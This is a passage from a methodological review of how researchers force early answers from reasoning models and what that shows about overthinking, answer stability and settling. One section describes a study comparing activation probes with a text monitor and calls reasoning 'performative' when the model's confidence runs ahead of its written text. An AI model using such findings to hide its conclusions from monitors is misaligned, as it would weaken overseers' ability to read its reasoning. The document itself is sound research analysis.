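Many models also favour certain positions in the list. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) rotated the order of the options in *FREAK*, a benchmark of images that contradict common sense, and averaged the results. The rotation has to happen before the model reasons, because the trace refers to the options by letter. The researchers then recorded the correct option's probability after each reasoning step for three families of vision models. In over 70% of the failures, the model favoured a wrong option from the start and became more certain of it. Without the rotation, some of that early preference might have been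 due to the option's position.

### Answers longer than one token

Reading only the next token fails when different answers begin the same way. Some tokenizers split numbers into digits, so 12 and 18 both begin with the token "1", and the next-token probabilities cannot tell them apart. The probability of a longer answer y₁…yₙ is a product:

P(y₁…yₙ | prefix, cue) = P(y₁ | prefix, cue) × P(y₂ | prefix, cue, y₁) × …

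If "1" has a probability of .9 and "8" follows it with a probability of .6, the probability of writing "18" is .54. This includes longer answers that start with "18", such as 180 and 18.5, so the probability of the answer 18 is .54 times the probability that the answer ends after the "8".

The calculation works only for answers the evaluator has listed in advance. It also treats "18", "18.0" and "eighteen" as separate strings, so the evaluator has to add up their probabilities. For open questions, sampling short answers and parsing them is usually simpler.

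Short samples don't help when the answer is a computer program. Nguyen and colleagues report that code answers averaged about 600 tokens and that the first few were usually a standard template, so a model may assign the opening tokens nearly full probability even when it has no solution. The researchers allowed five times as many tokens for these trial answers and slightly relaxed the stopping rules. They left out methods that needed a complete program at each checkpoint because those methods required too much computation. To track code answers, an evaluator would have to generate whole programs and group them by whether they pass the same tests, which would use up much of the computation saved by forcing an early answer.

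### Cue wording and continued reasoning

To check whether the wording of the cue mattered, Ballon and colleagues repeated the Qwen3 experiments with the closing marker alone and found the same overall patterns.

Other wordings have had large effects. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to GSM8K problems and replaced the line that states the answer with a remark about verifying the computation. Phi-3-mini then gave an answer with the sign reversed in 58 of 100 cases. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 94 of 100, and its accuracy was 6%. A more neutral sentence, saying only that the calculation gives the result, raised accuracy to 27% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90% for Phi-3-mini. The preceding steps were the same, so the difference in accuracy came from one sentence with no mathematical content.

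It is sensible to repeat part of the evaluation with two or three differently worded cues. If the leading answer changes at different checkpoints with each cue, the switches depend on the cue at least as much as on the trace.

A model may also keep reasoning after its reasoning block is closed, by deriving equations, testing alternatives or revising its conclusion in the text of its answer. Nguyen and colleagues found cases of continued reasoning after a forced stop. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that six models still wrote out reasoning before some answers when their reasoning mode was switched off, least often on true-or-false questions and most often on open-ended ones.

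If a model keeps reasoning after the closing marker, the effect on the path depends on the readout. If the evaluator reads only one token, the continued reasoning appears as probability outside the listed options. If the evaluator samples a short answer, the sample may reach the token limit before the answer. With a generous limit, the model may solve the rest of the problem and then answer, which moves the forced distribution towards the continuation distribution. A comparison between models could then reflect how reliably each one stops reasoning at the closing marker.

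A model may have an answer even when its reply is unreadable. *ThinkLess* (2025) closed the reasoning block at various early points, which often produced badly formatted output. Correcting the format by hand recovered much of the lost accuracy. Starting the answer field in the cue should prevent many of these failures. It also leaves less room for further reasoning, although a strict format may lower accuracy on questions where the model needs a few more words.

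### Answers copied from the text

A forced answer may come from a sentence in the trace that states an answer, with little influence from the steps before it. Garcia tested this by combining correct or corrupted steps with a correct or wrong last line. Qwen2.5-3B gave the correct answer in these shares of cases:

| | Correct answer in last line | Wrong answer in last line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
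| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

The last line affected the final answer far more than the steps did, and its position also mattered. When Garcia put a wrong answer at the end of correct steps, Qwen2.5-7B gave that answer 59% of the time, compared with 2% when the wrong answer was in a header before the question. The effect also appeared when Qwen2.5-3B was given solutions it had generated itself.

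Larger models followed the wrong last line less often, but not uniformly. Qwen2.5-32B followed it 1% of the time, while Qwen3-14B followed it 48% of the time.

The confound can make the final steps of a trace seem more important than they are. When Garcia corrupted the last third of each solution, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points if the solutions had included the answer line, but by only four points if that line had been removed beforehand.

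Wang and Wei found much less dependence on explicit answers. Deleting every sentence that declared an answer had little or no effect on accuracy, and removing more and more text from the end lowered accuracy gradually, without the sudden drop expected if the model were copying a stated answer. This is compatible with Garcia's result, because deleting a statement leaves reasoning that supports the same answer, whereas Garcia's wrong line contradicts the reasoning. A model can therefore be capable of inferring an answer from the steps and still follow a sentence that states a different one.

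Forced answers are most likely to mislead when the model tries out an answer in its trace and then rejects it. If the text contains "so the answer is 12" and the checkpoint falls just after it, a small model may well repeat 12, even if it would have found the mistake by continuing. The hint experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how much forced answers can differ from continuations, since the forced answers followed an inserted wrong answer and the continuations did not. To test whether a switch in the forced answer came from a sentence that states an answer, an evaluator can delete that sentence, force an answer again and see whether the switch disappears.

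Copying cannot explain the whole rise in accuracy along a trace, because early prefixes usually contain no answer to copy. Garcia also had Qwen2.5-3B write its own solutions to 200 GSM8K problems and forced an answer after each step. Accuracy was 1.5% with no steps, 2% after one, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% for complete solutions, so the model evidently needed the intermediate results on these problems.

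### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some experimental models reason without writing text. At each step, the model feeds a vector from its internal state back into itself instead of choosing a token, and it writes an answer after a fixed number of steps. With no text to cut, an evaluator can use each step as a checkpoint instead.

*Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the path in two ways, neither of which needs a trained probe. The first is to stop the model after a given number of steps and have it write a complete answer. The paper does this with small models built on GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters. For one GPT-2 model, accuracy on GSM8K was 36.6% after four steps, 41.2% after five and 42.1% after all six. On SVAMP it was 41.5%, 41.0% and 41.0%, so the last two steps did not improve accuracy.

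The other way is to convert the vector at each step into probabilities over the model's vocabulary and record the probabilities of the candidate answers. Chen and colleagues used logic problems in which the model must follow links through a graph. Candidates further along the graph tended to gain probability at later steps (rank correlation .83). Once the correct answer had taken the lead, later steps still changed the leading candidate, with a correction rate of 16.1% and a reversal rate of 15.6%.

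A vector can contain information that later steps use but its most probable token doesn't convey. When the researchers replaced one vector with the representation of its most probable token and let the model continue, the correct answer emerged much later, while a random change of similar size had little effect. Early readings can also mislead if the model learned to answer only after the full number of steps. A wrong answer at step three may then mean that the model already has the result but can't yet express it, much like a text model that gives a badly formatted reply when its reasoning stops early.

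## Does further reasoning lose correct answers?

A reasoning model can reach the correct answer partway through a trace, keep reasoning and end on a wrong one. Researchers call this harmful overthinking, and they disagree about how common it is. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, reported that Qwen3's accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA would rise from 55.8% to 77.9% if each trace stopped at the first point where a forced answer was correct. A few months later, Zhou and colleagues found that a small model that had reached a correct answer lost it only 3.6% of the time when it kept reasoning, and that perfect stopping would add about two points of accuracy. The studies used different models and questions, but much of the difference between their results probably comes from how many chances each study gave a model to be right by luck.

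### Stopping at the first correct prefix

Caldarella and colleagues split each trace at its line breaks and forced an answer after every line, starting with no reasoning at all. They then used the known correct answer to find the first prefix at which the forced answer was right. If the final answer is right too, they call the remaining text verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens but does no harm. If the final answer is wrong, the trace counts as harmful overthinking. Let zᵢ be 1 if the forced answer after line i is correct and 0 otherwise, and let N be the last line. Then

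harmful = 1 if zᵢ = 1 for some i < N and z_N = 0

and the harmful rate is the average over all questions.

| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Whole trace | First correct prefix | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

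On six benchmarks with questions about pictures, the gains for five multimodal models ranged from about 4 points to more than 20.

Stopping each trace at its first correct prefix always raises accuracy by the harmful rate, because the traces with a correct prefix are those that end correctly plus the harmful ones, which reach a correct answer but end with a wrong one.

The AIME results may come from only a few traces. The 2025 competition had 30 problems, and 58.3% of 30 is 17.5, so the figures can't come from one trace for each of the 30 problems. Qwen3's percentages match 3, 7 and 11 correct out of 12, and InternS1's match 2, 7 and 13 out of 18, though multiples of these totals would also fit. The paper doesn't state how many problems it used. If Qwen3's harmful rate comes from 4 traces out of 12, its 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 61%.

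Qwen3's score of 25.0% without any reasoning is also surprisingly high. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.6% and 1.8% for two Qwen3 models on 90 AIME problems. The higher score could be due to an unusually easy selection of problems, or to the model continuing to reason in its forced answers.

### New continuations from correct points

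Zhou and colleagues took traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generated for MATH-500 and forced an answer every 512 tokens. In 379 traces, at least one forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens was correct. They sampled four new continuations from the first such point in each trace, regardless of how the original trace ended, and kept the original limit of 4,096 tokens.

The forced answer is correct at all 379 points, so any continuation that ends with a wrong answer is a loss. Continuations were correct 96.4% of the time, an average loss of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations were correct at 348 of the points, and at least two were wrong at 13 points.

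A few problems accounted for much of the loss. In another run, the researchers sampled eight traces for each of 367 harder problems. In 3.4% of the traces, an early forced answer was correct but the final answer was wrong. Ten problems produced 40% of these cases, and on five problems it happened in at least five of the eight traces. Further reasoning therefore does lose correct answers on some problems, even by this study's low estimate.

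The 3.4% figure is most comparable to Qwen3's 22.1% harmful rate on GPQA, because both count traces that had a correct forced answer but ended wrong. Difficulty alone does not explain the gap. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's final accuracy was 48.8%, below Qwen3's on GPQA, yet only 3.8% of its traces lost an early correct answer. Sampling new continuations doesn't explain the gap either, since 12 of the 379 original traces (3.2%) ended wrong, close to the 3.6% for new ones.

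### How hindsight inflates the loss

Both studies use the known correct answer to choose the stopping point. This hindsight matters most when a trace offers many chances to be right by luck. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options and makes five independent guesses, the last of which is its final answer. At least one guess will be correct

1 − .75⁵ = 76%

of the time. Final accuracy is 25%, so the harmful rate is 51%. But the fifth guess is as good as any other, and stopping earlier would gain nothing on average.

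Chance could explain the entire GPQA result. Qwen3's final answer was wrong in 44.2% of cases, and in half of those an earlier forced answer had been correct. Two random picks among four options would include the correct one 44% of the time, and three would include it 58% of the time, so two or three independent picks per wrong trace would be enough to produce this result. Qwen3's traces averaged 126 lines, with a forced answer after each, though neighbouring answers are probably the same in most cases. In the study described earlier, Datta and colleagues counted about three brief flips per trace in Qwen3 models.

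Zhou and colleagues gave each trace far fewer chances to count as a harmful case. A trace had at most eight checkpoints, of which only the first four counted as early, and the problems had open answers instead of multiple-choice options. The researchers also tested closer checkpoints on 240 traces and found 5 harmful cases with checkpoints every 1,024 tokens, 5 with checkpoints every 512, and 7 with checkpoints every 256. In the two additional cases, the forced answer had been correct only briefly, between two of the original checkpoints. Adding checkpoints cannot remove a case, so forcing an answer after every line could have raised their rate further.

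Choosing the best stopping point in hindsight would inflate accuracy even if measurement were more precise. Suppose a forced answer early in a trace has a 50% chance of being correct. By the end, the forced answer is certain to be right in half the traces and certain to be wrong in the other half. Average accuracy is 50% wherever the model stops. Someone who picks the best point of each trace afterwards will choose the end of the traces that finish right and the beginning of those that finish wrong, which gives an average accuracy of 75%.

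The cue may also contribute to the gap. Caldarella and colleagues introduce the forced answer with "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", while Zhou and colleagues close the reasoning block and ask for a final answer. In a check on 160 prefixes, Zhou's team closed the block without asking for an answer, and the model gave no answer 69% of the time. When it did answer, the cued and uncued answers were both right or both wrong in 85.7% of cases. The other 14% is several times as large as the 3.6-point loss, so the choice of cue could noticeably change the result.

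Caldarella and colleagues tested their method with a reworded cue, new random seeds and a different parser. The position of the first correct prefix correlated strongly between versions, and changing the cue weakened the correlation most. However, questions that a model answers immediately or never gets right would alone produce a strong correlation. The test also does not show how often the same prefix would give the correct answer again.

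They also had a judge model classify the errors in 4,842 harmful traces from the picture benchmarks. Most were faulty logic or misreadings of the picture, and few were calculation errors. In one trace, the model really did lose a correct answer, changing its count from 6 to 5 after misjudging how many bricks were missing on one side of a drawing. But the judge had to assign every trace to one of these three kinds of error and had no category for a lucky guess that the model later abandoned.

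### Multiple-choice and free-form questions

The paper answers the luck objection by comparing question formats. If early correct answers were random, they should be more common on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is more likely to be right. Yet among traces with a correct prefix, the harmful share was .11 for multiple-choice questions and .24 for free-form ones.

This is good evidence that blind guessing doesn't explain the losses on free-form questions, because an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and five random guesses would almost never include the right one.

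Hindsight can still inflate the free-form figure, because a model's answers may vary among only a few candidates. If the correct one comes up with probability .3 each time, five independent attempts will include it at least once 83% of the time. The correct number may also appear in the text as an intermediate result or as a candidate that the model is about to reject. A forced answer can copy it from there, as Garcia's experiments with altered last lines suggest.

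The two formats also use different questions. Among the picture benchmarks, the mathematics sets MathVision and MathVerse had the longest traces and the largest losses. If many of the free-form questions come from those sets, the free-form traces had more lines, and therefore more attempts, as well as more wrong final answers that could count as losses. A fairer test would give a model the same questions with and without the answer options.

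### Picking the highest value in other studies

Guan and colleagues estimate the loss with step-wise truncation probing. They sampled 16 traces per question from six models on 963 questions, cut the traces into steps of about 256 tokens, and sampled 16 answers after each step. For every trace, they took the highest share of correct answers at any point and subtracted the share at the end. The average loss was 9.03 percentage points, but it varied by benchmark: 1.8 on MATH-500, 4.9 on AIME, 12.4 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and 17.0 on GPQA.

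The choice of benchmark seems to explain part of the disagreement between the two main studies, since the figure is low for MATH-500 and high for GPQA. GPQA's high figure also fits the luck explanation, because GPQA is the only multiple-choice set of the four. LiveCodeBench fits that explanation less well, because a random guess cannot pass a program's tests.

Sampling noise inflates the highest estimated share of correct answers in a trace. GPQA traces averaged about 5,700 tokens, which gives about 23 positions. If the true share were .50 at every position, the highest of 23 independent estimates would average .74, and the trace would appear to lose 24 points. The bias is much smaller for traces whose answers are nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

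Guan's team measured the loss with 4, 8, 12 and 16 answers sampled at each position and got 11.07, 9.87, 9.34 and 9.03 points. These values closely fit a constant plus a term inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. Extending that curve to an unlimited number of answers gives a loss of about 7 points, so noise may account for roughly two of the nine points lost with 16 answers. The other seven still depend on picking the best point of each trace afterwards.

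An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely*, examined whether models could answer correctly partway through responses that ended up wrong. They used two 1.5-billion-parameter models on problems from the MATH training set and split the responses at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They forced ten short answers after each segment and recorded the highest share of correct answers that any segment in the response produced. This share was high for many wrong responses.

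Taking the maximum inflates this result too. If the true chance of a correct forced answer were .20 after each of 50 segments, the estimated share would reach .50 or more at least once in 81% of responses. Only shares close to 1 are strong evidence that the model had the answer at that point.

An and colleagues also rebuilt the wrong responses, which turned 15.6% of them into correct ones for one model and 7.8% for the other. Their procedure cuts a response at the first segment where all ten forced answers are correct, which would rarely happen by chance. If no segment qualifies, it keeps the whole response. In both cases, it then samples four new endings and keeps a correct one if there is one. Four attempts with a 4% chance each would produce at least one correct ending 15% of the time. To separate the recovery of lost answers from the effect of extra attempts, they would have to report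 the repairs that came from qualifying segments and score those repairs on new samples.

### The survivor effect

Another common argument for harmful overthinking is that plots of accuracy against the number of tokens often show accuracy falling after a few thousand tokens. If the plot includes only traces that are still running, average accuracy can fall without any trace losing a correct answer, because traces on easy questions tend to finish early and the remaining questions are harder.

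Suppose ten traces are still running at 1,000 tokens, and seven of them have a correct forced answer. Five of those seven finish before 2,000 tokens, which leaves two correct traces and three incorrect ones. By 2,000 tokens, one of the incorrect traces has become correct. Accuracy among running traces has fallen from 70% (7 of 10) to 60% (3 of 5), even though no trace lost a correct answer.

Zhou and colleagues split such a change exactly into two parts. Let A(T) be 1 if the forced answer at T tokens is correct and 0 otherwise, let τ be the length of the trace, and let M(T) be the average of A(T) over traces with τ ≥ T. For a later point T′,

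M(T′) − M(T) = E[A(T′) − A(T) | τ ≥ T′] + ( E[A(T) | τ ≥ T′] − E[A(T) | τ ≥ T] )

The first term measures how accuracy changes from T to T′ among the traces still running at T′. The bracketed term is the survivor effect, which is those traces' accuracy at T minus the accuracy at T of all traces running then. In the example, the five surviving traces improve from 40% to 60%, which contributes +20 points. At 1,000 tokens, they were at 40% and the full group was at 70%, so the survivor effect contributes −30 points. The total change is −10 points.

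The researchers applied the formula to eleven combinations of model, benchmark and settings. These are some of the results, in percentage points, summed over 512-token intervals from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens (from 4,096 to 16,384 in the last row):

| Model and benchmark | Change among running traces | Change within the same traces | Survivor effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
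| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B, MATH-500 | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, MATH-500 | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MATH-500 | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500, longer limit | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

Accuracy among traces still running fell in ten of the eleven combinations, and in all ten the survivor effect was larger than the fall. Traces that kept running improved on average in every combination, although the 95% interval for the longer limit (−4.4 to +21.8) does not rule out a decline.

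A net improvement means that more traces gained a correct answer than lost one, so some traces may still have lost one. The comparison also leaves out traces that finish between T and T′, so it would miss a correct answer lost just before the end. Keeping finished traces in the average, with their final answers, avoids both this omission and the survivor effect.

The token limit is similarly misleading when researchers plot final accuracy against response length. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens, but by only 2.4 points among traces that ended on their own. The longest group consisted largely of traces that had run out of tokens.

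The survivor effect may also explain a result in *Thinking Past the Answer*. Caldarella and colleagues report that the probability of remaining correct drops quickly after the first correct prefix and levels off near .2 after about 100 further lines. But averaged over the picture benchmarks, 87% of traces with a correct prefix also ended correctly. The average trace on those benchmarks had only about 17 lines, so a curve that extends past 100 lines probably describes a small group of unusually long traces. Another possible explanation is that a trace counts as lost in the curve after a single wrong forced answer, even if it recovers.

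### How much accuracy better stopping could add

Zhou and colleagues measured the potential gain from stopping early with an oracle, a hypothetical stopping rule that has access to the correct answer. It stops each trace at the first checkpoint where the answer is correct and lets the trace finish if there is none. On held-out test traces, the oracle raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model (110 traces) and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model (80 traces). Each gain amounts to two more correct answers, and the confidence intervals for the gains are 0 to 4.5 points and 0 to 6.2 points. No rule limited to the same checkpoints could do better on these traces, but an oracle with more checkpoints might find more correct answers, including lucky guesses.

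In the much larger data set from Guan and colleagues, the apparent gain shrinks when an oracle has less freedom to pick out lucky points. Forced answers at the end of the full trace were correct 72.3% of the time. An oracle that chose the best stopping point for each trace reached about 81%. One that had to set a single token limit per question for all 16 traces reached about 76%, and one that could only choose between no reasoning and full reasoning for each question reached about 73%. Averaging over 16 traces removes much of the luck. But luck explains only part of the drop from 81% to 76%, because a shared limit also can't adjust to traces that reach the answer at different lengths.

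Practical rules, which don't use the correct answer, have done worse than full reasoning in both of the main studies. Zhou and colleagues tried 44 versions of stopping and voting rules on the smaller model, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Caldarella and colleagues stopped their picture models once the forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of lines. Accuracy was 66.5% without early stopping, 64.3% when the rule required five lines and 63.2% when it required two. These rules may still be useful because they save tokens.

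Caldarella's team also reports that early stopping raised the harmful rate, from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-line rule. This conflicts with their definition, under which accuracy plus the harmful rate equals the share of traces with a correct prefix. Cutting traces short cannot increase that share, yet the sum rises from 76.6% to 82.7%. They presumably measured the settings differently.

Zhou and colleagues found only a small loss, but this may not hold for other tasks or larger models. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and all the questions were mathematical. They found no harmful traces on the 2024 AIME, but only 12 of the 120 traces had an early correct answer to lose. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models make more errors when they reason for longer. Claude models became increasingly distracted by irrelevant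 information as they reasoned. Models also shifted from relying on reasonable assumptions to relying on spurious correlations.

In *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) extended traces by inserting prompts such as "Wait". Accuracy rose at first and then declined. Because the models were made to continue, this result gives little indication of how often models lose correct answers in traces they write by themselves.

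### An experiment that could settle the question

A first check needs only the forced answers that Caldarella and colleagues already have. Each GPQA trace that ends in a wrong option leaves three other options, one correct and two wrong. If all three appeared equally often among the earlier forced answers, the models did not favor the correct option, and its disappearance would be ordinary fluctuation. If the correct option appeared much more often than the other two, the models probably had partly identified it as correct before they lost it.

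A full test would apply the continuation method of Zhou and colleagues to GPQA and all 30 problems of AIME 2025, with the models that showed the large losses:

1. Generate several traces per question and force an answer after every line.
2. Mark the first correct prefix of each trace. Also mark a point chosen without the correct answer, such as the first time that three forced answers in a row agree.
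3. At each marked point, sample new forced answers with at least two different cues, and new continuations under the original settings. Score only these new samples.
4. Repeat the analysis with fewer checkpoints on the same traces.

For Qwen3 on GPQA, 72% of the traces with a correct prefix ended correctly (55.8/77.9). New continuations from the first correct prefix should also be correct about 72% of the time, because the position of that prefix does not depend on the text that follows it. How often new forced answers at that prefix would be correct is unknown. If they were correct nearly every time, the model had a stable correct answer and lost it in more than a quarter of these traces. If they were correct only about 72% of the time, stopping there would gain nothing, and the reported 22-point improvement would come from choosing the stopping point in hindsight.

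Suppose that, at the points chosen without using the correct answer, forced answers were more accurate than the answers reached by continuing. Further reasoning would then be reducing accuracy, and a practical stopping rule could prevent that.

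## When the answer settles and what the remaining text does

In many traces, the forced answer stops changing long before the text ends. Some researchers conclude that the rest of the text is redundant, or that the model keeps deliberating after it has decided. The measurements partly support these conclusions, but they also show that an answer that looks settled can still be worth checking.

### Available, stable and stated answers

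An answer is available at a point in the trace if the model would give it when forced to answer there. It is stable if the forced answer does not change again before the trace ends, and stated when the text presents it as the conclusion.

Suppose the probabilities in trace A come from forced answers, and the text first presents 18 as the conclusion just before checkpoint 5. Then 18 is available at checkpoint 2, when it becomes the most probable answer. It is stable from checkpoint 4 and stated at checkpoint 5. At checkpoint 2, an evaluator cannot tell that 18 is about to fall behind again. Stability depends on all the later checkpoints, so an evaluator can establish it only once the trace is complete.

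A model may also state an answer that never becomes stable, for example by writing that the answer is 12, then finding a mistake and changing it to 18. In other cases, the model may be able to give the correct answer from the question alone, lose it while working through partial results, and return to it at the end.

### How often the forced answer changes

Datta and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning and recorded where the answer last changed. They used four tasks: multiple-choice questions, mathematics questions with one-token answers, writing a search query, and choosing a tool from a list. For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed in only 32% of queries and that the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change.

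Many changes are short-lived. The researchers count a brief flip when the forced answer departs for at most three sentences and then returns. To remove such flips, they use hold-for-k smoothing, which accepts a new answer only after it has appeared k times in a row. If Aᵢ is the forced answer after sentence i, the smoothed answer is

Sᵢ = Aᵢ if Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ = … = Aᵢ₋ₖ₊₁, and Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The leading answers in trace A are 12, 12, 18, 12, 18, 18. With k = 2, the smoothed sequence is 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 18. Smoothing reduces the three switches to one. The final switch to 18 registers at checkpoint 5 instead of 4, because the rule requires two 18s in a row. The rule uses only past answers, so software could apply it while the model is still writing.

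These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with the raw value before the slash and the smoothed value after it:

| Task | Traces in which the answer changes | Switches per trace | Brief flips per trace | Tokens after the last switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41% / 33% | 3.59 / 0.61 | 2.02 | 555 / 867 |
| Numeric answer | 81% / 77% | 7.15 / 1.64 | 3.40 | 847 / 1,193 |
| Search query | 47% / 37% | 0.85 / 0.41 | 0.26 | 148 / 107 |
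| Tool selection | 2% / 1% | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.14 | 647 / 856 |

Smoothing usually makes the answer appear to settle earlier, because without it a brief flip near the end of a trace would count as the last switch.

The headline figures seem to come from the smoothed data. Across the pooled smoothed traces from all four tasks, the answer changes in 31%, and the four smoothed token counts average 756. The raw figures are 37% and 549. Both headline figures also depend heavily on the mix of tasks. The model almost never changed its choice of tool, but it changed its numeric answer in about four out of five traces.

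The token average probably leaves out every trace whose answer never changed. All the tokens in such a trace come after the answer settled, so including these traces would have pushed the share for tool selection close to 100%, but the reported share is 41%, or 57% after smoothing. If these traces were left out, the smoothed figure for tool selection is based on only about 12 of 1,000 traces, yet it makes up a quarter of the 760-token average.

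Smoothing can also miss a change at the end of a trace. If the forced answers are 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 18, the smoothed answer stays at 12 and the trace counts as one whose answer never changed, even though its last sentence changed the answer to 18. Comparing the last smoothed answer with the model's actual answer would show how often this happens.

A settled answer can be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, accuracy was only 5.2%, but the smoothed answer never changed in 49% of traces, so most of those traces must have had a wrong answer from start to finish. On the 2026 AIME, only 16% of the tokens came after the last change in the raw answer, compared with 33% after the last change in the smoothed answer.

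### Comparing the model's activations with its text

Forced answers show what the model would reply, and the model's internal activations may contain similar information. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final choice from part of its trace. They used the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on two sets of four-option questions, MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU) and GPQA Diamond. At each point in a trace, they forced an answer and also obtained predictions from:

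- **An activation probe.** It combines the activations at all the tokens so far, giving some more weight than others. Simpler probes that used only one token performed close to chance.
- **A text monitor.** Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the trace up to that point. It names the option the text has committed to, or replies "N/A" if the text doesn't yet point to one.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the beginning, while the monitor caught up only later. For R1 on GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of an answer but its text does not reveal this. They measure it by how much faster the monitor's accuracy rises than the accuracy of the other two methods:

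| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | .417 | .505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | .012 | .010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | .435 | .334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA Diamond | .227 | .185 |

A value near 0 means that the accuracies rise at the same rate. R1's values differ greatly between the two benchmarks, which fits the explanation that MMLU mostly tests recall while GPQA requires working out the answer. GPT-OSS's values on GPQA Diamond are still about half of those on MMLU-Redux, so harder questions do not always bring the value close to 0.

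Because the measure compares rates of change, it can miss a constant gap. If the probe were right 40 percentage points more often than the monitor throughout the trace, the score would be 0. The monitor's instructions also contribute to the gap by letting it reply "N/A" until the text points to an answer. Its early failures therefore show that the text does not yet contain a conclusion, not that the model was concealing one.

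Two of R1's traces illustrate the difference. The first question is what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability above 90% from the first step, yet the text began with a statement about needing to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. The second question is what a print statement outputs in Python 3. The probe's confidence in option B rose to 90% while the text discussed Python 2 syntax. At step 38 the text turned to the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Stopping at 90% confidence would have saved tokens on both questions but returned the wrong choice on the second.

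Expressions of doubt are a weak guide to the model's confidence. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Steps containing backtracking, reconsideration or a stated realisation made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such steps reflect real uncertainty, but they also occur in confident traces, and easier questions could explain some of the difference. The timing of these steps was not consistently linked to shifts in the probe's confidence either. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift as at other times, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the text tended to change before the probe's confidence did.

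### Sudden jumps and gradual settling

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence that settles the answer. They forced an answer after every sentence in traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic and science questions. Their "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest rise in the probability of the leading answer. For gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens for Gemma and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark.

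They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test this, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on the 2025 AIME by up to 5 in either direction, then forced an answer. In one condition they altered the text up to the boundary and removed the rest. In the other they kept the whole trace and altered only the text after the boundary. These are the shares of answers that stayed the same:

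| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison is biased towards that result. Altering the later text left the model with an intact copy of the earlier text, which was enough to produce the answer, whereas altering the earlier text left it with no intact copy of anything. The later text does have some effect, because altering half of its numbers changed 28% of answers.

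The researchers also kept only traces in which reasoning had made a large difference, dropping those whose forced answer was already correct without reasoning and those in which the full text raised confidence by less than .5. Every remaining trace therefore had to contain a substantial rise in confidence somewhere. The filter also removes the easy recall questions on which answers are available from the start. This may explain why Scalena and colleagues found that settling depends mainly on the model family, while Boppana and colleagues found that it depends on difficulty.

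In the grid-world study by Okcu and colleagues, the preferred move typically settled near the middle of the trace, and the change looked more gradual. The probability of the move the agent eventually made averaged .35 in the first tenth of the trace and .92 in the last quarter. The preferred move switched six times per trace on average, so attributing each decision to a single sentence would be inaccurate. The gradual rise in the average would not show this on its own, because traces that each had one sudden jump at a different point could also produce it.

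The preference usually settled well before the written reasoning committed to a move. The researchers found a sentence that committed to a move in 753 decisions, and in all but one of them the forced answer had already stopped changing by that point. The median lead was 523 tokens. The probability of the eventual move rose in almost the same way when the researchers used only the text before the first mention of a move as a candidate, so copying does not explain the lead.

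### Late settling in arithmetic

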